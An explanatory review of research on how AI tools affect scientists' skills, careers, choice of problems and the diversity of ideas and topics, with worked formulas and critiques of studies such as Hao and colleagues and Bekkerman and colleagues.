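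Others in the survey thought they could feel it happening. One had begun asking AI to explain papers step by step, and found that each time they skipped the struggle, the next paper was harder to read unaided. Another got stuck less often thanks to AI's suggestions but had missed obvious observations that were not among them: "If you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th". This second effect, which concerns ideation itself, is subtler than a loss of ability, since the person could presumably still have found the sixth idea but had stopped looking.

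Such reports are useful, but people are poor judges of their own abilities, and the survey also contains reports in the other direction. One mathematician understood papers much faster because AI answered questions that would once have waited for a meeting. Another stopped proving technical lemmas after spending two weeks on a wrong proof and then seeing AI immediately find a short, correct one. This mathematician now concentrated on concepts and wasn't sure whether that was good or bad.

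Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, offers a theory of how skill might erode without the user noticing. "Doom researching" is his name for asking AI for one explanation or plan after another without turning any of it into understanding, a decision or finished work. He got the idea from his own experience of writing a thesis. His model follows what a person actually knows, K, from one exchange with the AI to the next:

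K(next) = K(now) + a × S + b × E − c × O

S is the effort the person puts into drawing material together, E is the effort they put into recalling or explaining it unaided, and O is how much of their thinking they hand to the AI. A second equation tracks how much the person believes they know. Fluent answers raise that belief, and discovering a gap lowers it. If the belief rises while their knowledge stays the same, the person feels ready to do something they cannot do.

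The model is a clear statement of the worry but not evidence for it. Adhikari estimated none of the values and assumed, through the minus sign, that handing over one's thinking reduces knowledge. He proposes an experiment in which people research a topic with no AI, with AI under a fixed structure, or with AI used freely, then write about the topic and take recall tests. This would test what they had learned, but testing their ability to come up with ideas would require taking the AI away and asking for new ones.

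At least one experiment has tested how people do creative work alone after using AI, though not with scientists. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2025), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, gave creative-thinking tasks to 1,100 people, some with help from a language model, and then had everyone work alone. The help improved performance while it lasted, but there were signs that people who had received it did worse afterwards than those who had not. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found a similar pattern in high-school mathematics. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than classmates without one, but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version designed to give hints rather than answers largely avoided the harm.

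These experiments make skill loss plausible, and the second suggests that the design of the tool matters as much as its use. But they fall far short of showing that a working scientist who uses AI for five years will have worse ideas. A scientist already has the knowledge that a pupil is trying to acquire, and coming up with a research question draws on that knowledge far more than a short creativity task does. It would be reasonable to worry more about doctoral students than about their supervisors, since the students have yet to build the skill.

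Several supervisors are acting on that worry without waiting for better evidence. Gao Zefeng, a physicist at Renmin University of China, told Guangming Daily that his students may use AI to help write code but must analyse their results and write their papers without it. At OpenAI, by contrast, attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours where researchers could bring a failing experiment, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI counts this as time saved, since agents now solve those problems. But newcomers may also have fewer chances to watch an experienced colleague work through a problem.

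### Are young researchers leaving?

The fullest account of how AI affects motivation to do research comes from mathematics. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students (about 85%) and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Of the 266 who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said they had become less likely to do so over the previous couple of months. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected AI to make an academic post harder to get. DeepTech reports that more than three quarters felt less motivated to do research.

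The survey's organisers, all at MIT, rightly call it an informal temperature check. They asked colleagues to forward it to departments, and it spread further through group chats, so the response rate is unknown. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to respond. No earlier survey exists for comparison, and young academics worried about jobs long before language models. But the mood may have darkened since the survey, because nearly all the answers arrived before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI solutions to open problems, and all the answers arrived before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

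The survey also measured expectations, not departures. DeepTech presents the 69.9% as a fall in people's willingness to stay, but the question was about likelihood, and someone who wants to stay may still think it less likely because she expects fewer jobs. The difference matters for policy because more posts might keep young mathematicians who fear for their prospects, but will not keep those who are losing interest.

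Their comments suggest that both are happening. One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor and a $40,000 grant for a postdoc. Another feared that employers would come to expect dozens of papers from job applicants. DeepTech reports that over half of those who used AI in their research did not enjoy it. Of the subscribers who said how they paid for it, 62% used their own money. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive tier of ChatGPT. Much of this spending seems to come from fear of falling behind people who have the strongest models.

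The most common complaint about the work itself in the published comments is that AI might finish a problem first. One respondent had already turned away from at least two projects because a model might solve in one attempt what would take a person two months. Another thought that partial results were no longer publishable, since somebody could use AI to finish the work before the paper came out. Students would then lose their traditional starting point, the small, safe problems that older colleagues have no time for. One respondent's first paper came from such a problem and consisted of simple but tedious calculations extending an older student's work. AI could do those calculations now, but the respondent advised giving them to a student anyway.

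Something similar may be happening to entry-level work outside mathematics. Zhu Chen, the economist whose agents generate candidate questions, told Guangming Daily that she used to look for programming ability when she hired research assistants, but that AI has greatly lowered the level required. That could open the job to people with better ideas and weaker coding skills, or it could mean fewer jobs, and one professor's remark isn't enough evidence to tell which.

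Mathematics is not typical of the sciences, because no other field has seen AI solve so many of its famous problems so quickly, but it may be a good guide to what happens in other fields once AI does the same there. The mathematicians disagreed about the change, and a few welcomed it. One hoped that a large number of AI results would end the pressure to publish, which had produced many worthless papers even before AI.

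### Do people still choose the problems?

A common reply is that people still ask the questions AI answers, and that they have more time for harder questions when they don't have to work out the answers themselves. Xu Xun, chief scientist at the Chinese genomics company BGI, told Guangming Daily that current AI can complete a discovery but can't pose an original problem. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) make a more careful version of the argument in *Mathematics of the Future*. They accept that AI can now produce decent mathematical results within an hour with little or no human help, and expect mathematicians to shift from owning theorems to judgment, vision and explaining what the theorems mean.

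As the reply says, people chose the problems in the 2026 cases, but most of those people are not the ones whose jobs are now in doubt. Erdős posed his question in 1946, the Riemann hypothesis is 167 years old, and computer scientists had wanted a better spanning-tree algorithm for decades. Picking a famous problem from a list also takes little of the judgment that the reply has in mind. The hard part was the idea for a solution, which in the spanning-tree case came from the AI.

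AI also proposes questions. Zhu's agents do, and so does Co-Scientist, which generates hypotheses once a researcher has given it a goal. People can still fairly claim to be better at telling which questions are worth asking. The economist's low opinion of the Zurich papers supports this, and so does the 2024 experiment, in which Si's picks from the AI's ideas scored higher on every measure than the agent's own picks. But this is an advantage in quality, and such advantages have not lasted long in mathematics recently. One survey respondent now spends more time on the big picture and on formulating problems, as predicted in the reply, but expects AI to be better at those too within about a year.

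There is some evidence that AI saves people time. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI, so the figure measures the gain from a better model, and the gain from using AI at all could be larger. But METR set the task, and timing the work doesn't show what people do with the hours they save.

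The mathematicians' comments on this were mixed. Some used the time to tidy and generalise their arguments, or to work on several projects at once. Others felt pressed to use it to write more papers. According to the reply, people will now have time for the hardest well-known problems, but some respondents had become afraid to work on these because a model might solve them first, after they had spent years trying. One of them now trusted only problems they had come up with themselves and that nobody had written down. If many people did the same, AI would lead researchers to ask more original questions, which Xu says only people can do, but also to keep those questions secret. This respondent had become afraid to discuss ongoing work.

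Etingof and Gerovitch argue that the outcome depends on what the profession rewards. They want departments to give less weight to lists of papers when hiring and more to talks, discussion, oral examination and mentoring, so that a young mathematician who understands a subject deeply can compete with one who has generated forty results. They also describe a kind of AI research laboratory where people think together and use AI output carefully. If hiring committees keep counting papers, researchers will probably use the time AI saves to produce more of them.

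People also have to learn to judge which problems are worth choosing. Aougab (2026) argues in *Navigating the AI crisis* that people cannot achieve any goal of mathematics without ample opportunity to study and think about it. He is responding to the view that funding should go to whoever or whatever produces the most truth, but his argument also applies to the view that AI can solve the problems as long as humans choose them. Mathematicians have so far developed their judgment by working on a great many problems, including small ones that AI can now finish in an afternoon. A department that wants people with that judgment in twenty years may have to pay students to solve problems that AI could solve.

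## Do people who use the same AI models get the same ideas?

Two researchers who ask the same model the same question can get the same idea, even if they have never met. Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many people rely on one algorithm, or on a few similar ones, and so make the same choices and mistakes. The term comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. In research, monoculture is likely to lead scientists to duplicate work and neglect alternatives.

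### How often twenty laboratories would collide

Suppose a model has 1,000 possible answers to a research question. Five are favourites, each with a 10% chance of coming up, and the other 995 share the remaining 50% equally. Two users who ask independently get the same idea with probability

P = p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₀₀₀²

where each p is the chance of one idea. The five favourites contribute 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 and the other 995 together add only about 0.00025, so the two users collide about 5% of the time. Twenty laboratories form 190 pairs, and on average about 9.5 of those pairs would have matching ideas. If all 1,000 ideas were equally likely, there would be about 0.2 matching pairs.

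The twenty laboratories would still have about 14 different ideas between them, so the field might look healthy even though about ten of the laboratories were working on the same four or five ideas. Some would discover the overlap only when they tried to publish, for example if two groups submitted proofs of the same result three hours apart.

Real laboratories ask different questions, supply their own data and reject suggestions, so they get the same idea less often than in the example. But a real model can be more repetitive than the example's model, which would produce about 870 distinct ideas in 4,000 attempts. The agent in Si and colleagues' 2024 experiment produced about 200.

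### Why models favour the same answers

Companies train their models on much the same text, and the models seem to get their preferences from it. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a model that had learned only to continue text and taught it to follow instructions with about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they planned to test. When they then asked it for metaphors about time, it already favoured the river.

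Next they added an example that compared time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt the comparison and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Changing that took five to seven copies of the sandwich example. When the added example used the comparison the model already produced most often, one copy was enough to make it dominant, in 48% to 92% of answers depending on the topic. Instruction training therefore amplified tendencies that the model had already learned from its original training text.

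Developers usually go on to train a model on human preferences, by showing people pairs of answers and rewarding the kind they choose. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to choose the more typical answer even when both are equally correct. The training can then exaggerate the majority's taste, as *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves. In the standard method, a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. If a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the model began with no preference, it ends up giving A and B in the ratio

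(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1 (a common setting), the ratio is about 58 to 1, so a 60% majority among the raters becomes a 98% majority in the model's answers.

This matters more in some cases than in others. In the four open models that Fortier and colleagues measured, answers were already very similar before preference training, which made them only modestly more similar. According to the fine-tuning paper, some models give more varied answers than the human examples they are supposed to match.

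Similar prompts also produce similar answers, so convergence is easy to overstate. Jiang and colleagues, who named the problem the Artificial Hivemind in 2025, asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time and reported that the answers formed two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Jiang's team had also treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with clearly different ideas exceeded that score because they answered the same request.

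There was still a real effect, since Jiang's same-prompt pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Also, 85% of the newer models' answers that gave a single metaphor used a river, so two such answers would match at least 72% of the time. But nobody had asked people the same question, and many of them might have said "river" too.

### Hypotheses for the same scientific puzzle

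A scientific puzzle gives a model much more information than a request for a metaphor does. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the largest test on such puzzles, the survey of 6,749 scientists that Evans reported. The researchers collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the puzzle behind each paper, and a filter removed text that gave away the paper's answer. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses for the puzzles, and the papers' authors rated a selection of them.

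The findings about variety come from comparing the texts of the hypotheses, not from the ratings. Evans reported that the 19 non-reasoning models converged on similar hypotheses, while the seven reasoning models ranged more widely, with a spread that did not differ significantly from that of the human authors. The gap between the two kinds of model also appeared with journal articles from 2026 that the models were very unlikely to have seen in training. On one measure, the spread for those articles was 0.90 for reasoning models and 0.70 for the others.

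Hypotheses from two models made by the same company were no more alike than hypotheses from competitors' models. A laboratory therefore has no reason to expect more distinctive ideas from switching to another company's model. Switching to a reasoning model might help, but it is hard to say how much. Bao and colleagues measured how widely a model's hypotheses vary across thousands of puzzles, but not how often a reasoning model repeats itself when twenty people ask it about the same puzzle.

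All the models proposed few null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. Nearly every model proposed one in fewer than 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.8% of papers for the human authors. Evans's account had suggested that the models proposed none. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors proposed a null hypothesis, no model did.

One puzzle, for example, asked how the mix of political views in people's social media feeds affects their feelings toward the opposing party over a period such as six months. The human authors predicted no effect, reasoning that hostility between parties rests on stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing views would reduce hostility, and the reasoning model o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan the user was. A researcher who asked both models would still have missed the possibility of no effect. The human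 authors may have had an advantage, since some could have seen preliminary results before they wrote down a hypothesis.

Even when AI suggests varied ideas, people can narrow the range by choosing similar ones. When scientists decided whether to pursue AI hypotheses they had rated, they gave about two and a half times as much weight to how likely a hypothesis was to be true as to how novel it was. If many scientists judge the same ideas to be safe, they will converge on them. But the scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work, which should help keep people in different specialities working on different ideas.

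Bao and colleagues then looked for similar patterns in 39 million papers on medicine and social science published from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that stated no null hypothesis or null result had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, especially in medicine. The subject matter of medical papers also briefly became more varied, then more similar.

The timing fits an influence from AI, but the analysis did not identify which researchers had used AI to find ideas. Work on many papers published in 2023 began before ChatGPT existed, so the first part of the rise probably has another cause. AI editing does not seem to explain the rise, because the proportion of null statements stayed the same when a model polished 100,000 abstracts from 2019.

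### Different subjects, same recipe

Two ideas can be about different subjects and still be the same kind of idea. In July 2026 Chen, Zhao and Cohan, in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the kinds of ideas that people and models produce. They took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked each model to propose a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted the human and AI ideas by the gap they addressed and the type of method they used. Its labels agreed well with those of two human checkers on a sample of 150 papers.

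| Source of ideas | Main gap is a missing link between separate bodies of work | Main method is combining existing approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| Nine models (range) | 47.1–64.2% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 49.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 71.1% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 52.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 59.1% | 30.7% |

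When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of the ideas from two of the models and in 2% of the human ideas. People were about ten times as likely as those models to propose replacing a specific part of an existing method. Of all the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human papers in the kinds of research gaps it chose, but about 35% of its ideas would still have had to move to another category to match them.

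The set-up probably explains some of the models' tendency to combine papers. The models received a few papers and an instruction to find gaps across them, which encourages proposals that join the papers together. The human researchers had no such instruction, and their ideas had passed peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. The tendency remained when the prompt was reworded and when two of the models received summaries of the full papers. But the models still started from a set of papers, while scientists often start from a failed experiment or an odd result.

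Chen and colleagues found that reasoning narrowed the range of ideas, whereas Bao's team found that reasoning models ranged more widely. Chen and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same two models, which isolates its effect better than comparing different models. But two models are a small sample, and the studies measured different things. A reasoning model could explore more subjects than other models and still propose combining two things each time.

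### Do coding agents analyse data in the same way?

Convergence could also affect researchers' choice of methods. Many-analyst studies give separate teams the same data and question to see how much their methods and answers differ. In one, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave that task to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

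The agents' approaches varied. The human teams ran 342 statistical analyses, Codex ran 359 and Claude Code ran 1,058. No agent's analysis matched a human team's on all 174 recorded choices, though the agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams'. The variation is good evidence against the simplest fear, that everyone who uses an agent would end up with the same analysis.

Some choices did narrow. Half of Claude Code's runs used the same set of 13 countries, compared with a quarter of the human teams, and both agents included Eastern Europe less often than people did. Alizadeh and colleagues overstate Codex's diversity when they say that it matched the human teams'. Codex ran about as many analyses as the human teams, but its analyses were much more alike. The paper scores the similarity of two analyses by dividing the number of choices they share by the number that appear in at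 least one of them. The typical score was 0.70 for two Codex analyses and about 0.45 for two human ones.

A larger test also found wide variation. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, including one on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Even among the 3,303 runs that passed an AI audit, conclusions differed on whether the data supported the hypothesis. Some of this variation came from the experiment's design, which used four models and five personas, ranging from sceptical to eager for confirmation. Moving from the most sceptical persona to the most eager raised the share of supportive conclusions by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

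Instructions can also lead agents to the same conclusion when their methods differ. Alizadeh's team told the agents to select results that fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the number of runs in which it concluded that the hypothesis was supported rose from 2 out of 20 to 18. If twenty researchers used a prompt like that, their agreement would be weak evidence about immigration, because it would result from the prompt.

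### When agreement is useful

In replication, different people are supposed to get the same answer. Alizadeh and colleagues also asked both agents to reproduce 72 published figures from an earlier immigration study. With the original code, both agents reproduced the figures exactly. With only a description of the methods, they almost never did, though they got the direction and statistical significance right 69% to 78% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from details the paper left out, such as how to treat a code that meant "no answer" in the income data. Bertran and colleagues suggest finding such omissions by having many AI analysts follow a published description and seeing where they diverge.

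Convergence is also harmless when a question has one correct answer that anyone can check, as with a calculation. Even when two laboratories unknowingly test the same hypothesis, the duplication may be useful because the second result checks the first. That check is weaker if both laboratories took their method from the same model, since they may share its mistakes. For example, if twenty agents misread the income code in the same way, comparing their results would not reveal the error.

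### Making the ideas more varied

The cheapest way to get more varied ideas is to ask for them in the prompt. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, told three models to make each answer stand out from others that might be generated for the same task. The average distance between answers rose by 0.04 to 0.06 on a scale where 0 means identical in meaning. Automatic quality scores also rose, and the cost increased by only about 10%. The tasks were stories, slogans and new uses for everyday objects, so the gains may not carry over to research, where an unusual idea is more likely to be wrong.

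Varied starting points worked better. Ibrahim and colleagues had the model name five broad directions, then generated 30 answers in each. Combining this with the instruction to stand out gave the best balance of variety, quality and cost. Showing the model earlier answers and asking for something different also worked well, but cost much more.

These figures measure variety within one user's set of ideas, not overlap between users. If twenty laboratories ask the same model for five research directions, they may all get the same five. Other prompting techniques have a similar limit. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts based on brainstorming and other creativity methods with five models. The prompts made the solutions more original, but the models' outputs remained alike.

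Laboratories that use the same model need different starting points to avoid getting the same ideas. They could use random seeds, which did about as well on novelty as carefully targeted ones in Choi and Song's experiment. Making a model produce its favourites even somewhat less often would also help, because the collision rate depends on the squares of the probabilities. If each of the five favourites in the worked example had a 5% chance instead of 10%, the twenty laboratories would produce about 2.5 matching pairs, down from 9.5.

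In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly addressed the problem of different users getting the same ideas. In a pilot, they gave a model the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and asked for one research direction for each. Two pairs of researchers received near-duplicates, and all four directions were about measuring uncertainty in the analysis of clinical images. Two matches among 276 possible pairs is about 0.7%, far below the 5% in the worked example, but the researchers came from three different areas and the model had information about each of them.

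Their system, DivAlign, builds a more detailed profile of each researcher, including past work, existing tools and open problems. It generates several directions for each person and has a language model score how well each direction fits. It then assigns directions one at a time, always choosing the remaining option with the highest value of

fit − λ × (similarity to the closest direction already assigned)

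where λ sets how strongly the system penalises overlap. Without the penalty, each researcher would simply get their own best-fitting direction.

Xu and colleagues tested DivAlign on 95 AI researchers. The average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.704 when the model worked from coarse profiles and made one suggestion per researcher. Detailed profiles and a choice of candidates lowered it to 0.663, and the penalty lowered it further to 0.608, while the directions kept 99.9% of their fit score. The penalty therefore reduced similarity slightly more than personalisation did. But a language model judged the fit, and nobody carried out the ideas to test their quality. The penalty also works only if one system sees everyone's suggestions, and laboratories that compete to publish first may not want to share theirs.

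## Is AI narrowing what science as a whole studies?

Even if every laboratory got different ideas from AI, science as a whole could still concentrate on fewer topics, because some topics suit AI much better than others. The best-known evidence of this comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. In it, Hao, Xu and colleagues argued that AI helps individual scientists but narrows the range of topics they study collectively. In November 2026, another team analyzed 2.5 million papers and found hardly any narrowing that it could attribute to language models. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams compared different things.

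### Finding the papers that used AI

Hao and colleagues took 41.3 million papers from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. The papers were published between 1980 and 2025 and covered biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team excluded computer science and mathematics because researchers in those fields mostly develop AI methods, and the study was about people who apply them.

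The team trained BERT, an early language model, in two rounds to find the papers that used AI. In the first round, it learned to distinguish papers in eight AI journals and conferences from a random 1% of the rest. It then identified other venues that published mostly AI work, and the team used papers from those venues as examples for the second round. Twelve experts checked a sample of 1,320 papers, with three experts on each paper, and agreed with one another almost perfectly. The model had an F1 score of 0.875 against their majority verdict, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that the model identified.

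The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most used AI to analyse data. Common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which work well on images. Principal component analysis, a statistical method older than the term "AI", also counted. Language models became common only in the latest papers. BERT read only titles and abstracts, where scientists would rarely mention asking a chatbot for a research question, so the study provides little direct evidence about the use of AI to generate research ideas.

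### What scientists gain from using AI

On average, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not.

A scientist who starts using AI should expect a much smaller productivity gain. The career analysis counted anyone who had published at least one AI paper as an AI user, and prolific authors have more chances to do that. If 0.75% of papers used AI purely at random, an author of 30 papers would have a 20% chance of counting as a user, and an author of three papers a 2% chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI had no effect on their productivity.

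In the supplement to a preprint of the same title (2024), Hao and colleagues make a fairer comparison. They matched scientists who began using AI in their third year with others who had similar early records and never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were getting 24% more citations a year and publishing 10% more papers. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI itself contributes to the advantage. That may be true, but scientists with similar early records can still differ in funding, ambition or choice of topic.

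### How they measured the range of topics

An embedding model called SPECTER 2.0 used each paper's title and abstract to place it as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. For a set of n papers at points p₁ to pₙ, Hao and colleagues found the average position, c, and then the distance from c to the farthest paper:

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖pᵢ − c‖

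There are far fewer AI papers than other papers, and a larger set of papers would tend to have a larger knowledge extent. The team therefore drew 1,000 papers of each kind at random, compared their knowledge extents, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

Knowledge extent depends on the single farthest paper in each sample, so it could fail to reflect where most papers lie. A second measure, entropy, shows how evenly papers are spread across the space. It was also lower for AI papers, which means they cluster more.

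The claim in the paper's abstract that AI adoption shrinks "the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%" goes beyond what the study measured. It measured a distance between points, not a number of topics, and it compared AI papers with other papers rather than science with AI to science without it. Adding a narrow set of papers narrows the literature only if the researchers would otherwise have studied something more unusual. Papers that share a technique also already have something in common, so papers that use electron microscopes, for example, would probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers in general. Hao's team used nanotechnology as a comparison for citations, and a similar comparison for the range of topics would show whether AI is unusual in this respect.

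Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) reached a similar result in a different way in *When AI Meets Science*. They used a language model to identify, from the abstracts of 227 million works, those that used AI as a method. In most fields, the five most popular topics accounted for a share of AI work about 20 percentage points larger than their share of other work. The concentration is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one measure, but this study again compares AI papers with the rest.

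### Crowds that don't talk to each other

Hao and colleagues also checked whether papers that cite the same earlier work go on to cite one another. If n papers cite the original and k citations run between them, their engagement is

2k / (n × (n − 1))

which is the share of possible citations that exist. Ten papers could have 45 citations among them, so nine citations would give a score of 20%. Scores were 22% lower when the original was an AI paper.

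The team calls the result "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular problem without engaging with each other. Some of them probably duplicate each other's work. Among papers that share a source, pairs that don't cite each other are usually further apart in subject than pairs that do, but they also include the closest pairs.

A more innocent explanation for part of this is that many AI papers offer a tool, and a geologist and a radiologist who use the same image-recognition tool have no reason to cite each other. The study also found that an AI paper and the papers citing it covered 3.46% more ground, on average, than a non-AI paper and the papers citing it, which fits this explanation.

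### The pull of plentiful data

Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists toward questions with plentiful data. Machine learning needs examples, so a scientist with a large dataset can get results quickly and show an improvement on a recognised benchmark. AlphaFold, the protein-structure system behind part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, learned from structures that biologists had already worked out. Questions about how natural phenomena began tend to have much less data, and the team expects scientists to study them less.

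The preprint's supplement tests this by counting words such as "data" and "dataset" in the titles and abstracts for each topic. Topics with more of these words tended to have a larger share of AI papers. The correlation was 0.24 in the machine-learning era (1980–2014), 0.36 in the deep-learning era (2015–2022) and 0.43 after that. A topic's earlier citations and its funding were almost unrelated to its use of AI.

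The rising correlation is suggestive, but even at 0.43 it accounts for only about 18% of the variation between topics. The word count is also a crude measure, because people who use machine learning tend to write "dataset" whatever they study. AI papers may therefore raise the count for their own topics. And when the team compared papers only within groups of topics with similar counts, AI papers still covered less ground. So plentiful data may explain some of the difference, but on this evidence not all of it.

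The design also cannot show whether the use of AI or the choice of topic came first. A radiologist may use AI because she already works with thousands of scans, in which case AI did not change her topic. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. They repeated the main analyses on the 4.8 million papers published since 2023 and got consistent results, but they again identified AI papers only from titles and abstracts.

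### Little change across whole disciplines

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, the November study by Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), looked for a change in whole disciplines after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, rather than trying to identify AI papers. The team collected the full text of papers from 2015 to 2025 in physics, mathematics, computer science, health sciences and life sciences, and measured how much the scientific terms overlapped in randomly chosen pairs of papers.

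Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, treats each paper as a set of proportions, such as 3% "neutrino" and 1% "detector". Call the proportions for two papers P and Q, and their average M. The entropy H of a set of proportions is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all its terms, and it is higher when a paper spreads its words over more terms. The distance is

√( H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2 )

The distance is 0 if the two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they share none. Suppose each paper uses two terms equally often and they have one term in common. Then H(M) is 1.5, H(P) and H(Q) are both 1, and the distance is √0.5, or about 0.71. Real papers chosen at random from a discipline have so little in common that the average distance is around 0.98. The team averaged 100,000 pairs for each discipline and year.

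In physics and mathematics the average barely moved. In computer science it fell by 0.016 over the decade, but the decline began long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after its release. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to the field's growing focus on deep learning and generative AI. So AI did narrow computer science, by becoming a common subject of its research. "Language model" rose from the 970th most common term in computer science papers in 2015 to the 28th in 2025.

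Papers in the health and life sciences became more similar much faster after 2022, but much of the similarity came from standard passages on licences, conflicts of interest, ethics approval and author contributions, which journals increasingly require. When the team removed 105 terms found in such passages, most of the apparent narrowing disappeared, and the rest did not reach their threshold for statistical significance.

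This is a good warning for anyone who measures topics from full text, but the filter may have removed too much. The 105 terms include "datasets", "data processing", "statistical analysis" and "study design", and Bekkerman and colleagues concede that some of the terms can also occur in the research text. Hao's team used words about data to identify data-rich topics, so if biomedical researchers were moving toward such topics, the filter would remove some of the evidence.

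The health sciences result is also less settled than the paper's title suggests. In a further test on the filtered terms, the data favoured a faster decline after 2022 by about seven to one. That support disappeared when the team left out 2025, so it may reflect one unusual year or the start of a change that takes time to show up in published papers. With only three years of data after ChatGPT's release, the study can put an upper limit on the size of any change but can't rule one out.

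### Why the two studies disagree

| | Hao and colleagues | Bekkerman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | AI papers with other papers | All papers before and after 2022 |
| Period | 1980–2025 | 2015–2025 |
| Text | Titles and abstracts | Full text |
| Papers count as close if they | Have similar meanings | Use the same terms |
| Range of a set of papers | Distance from the centre to the farthest paper | Average distance between random pairs |

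The most important difference is probably what each study compares. Suppose AI papers made up 10% of a discipline, far more than Hao's team found. Only 1% of random pairs would consist of two AI papers. If those pairs were 5% closer together than other pairs, the discipline's average distance would fall by about 0.0005, which is no more than the usual variation in Bekkerman's yearly figures. AI papers could therefore be as narrow as Hao and colleagues say without noticeably changing the average for the whole discipline.

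The distance measures also differ in sensitivity. SPECTER can place two papers near each other when they describe the same idea in different words, while the Jensen-Shannon distance treats "tumour" and "neoplasm" as unrelated. An average over random pairs also barely reflects the rare papers at the edge of a field, which determine knowledge extent. Applying both measures to the same papers would show how much of the disagreement comes from these differences.

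Language models may not have had much time to affect what people study. A survey cited in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) found that scientists used them mostly for writing and coding, and less for generating hypotheses.

### Broader scientists, safer proposals

Individual scientists seem to be branching out. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 mostly biomedical scientists. The average scientist published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, and the share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that scientists who adopt language models cite more varied work, including books and less-cited papers.

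Zheng and colleagues found that papers spread more evenly over some 3,000 topics in major fields after 2022, and that scientists who left their own field went to a wider set of others. So scientists were not all branching out into the same few fields, which could have narrowed science as a whole. AI may not have caused the broader spread, because the scientists whose writing showed the most signs of AI were already more exploratory before ChatGPT existed. But the gap between them and other scientists grew afterwards.

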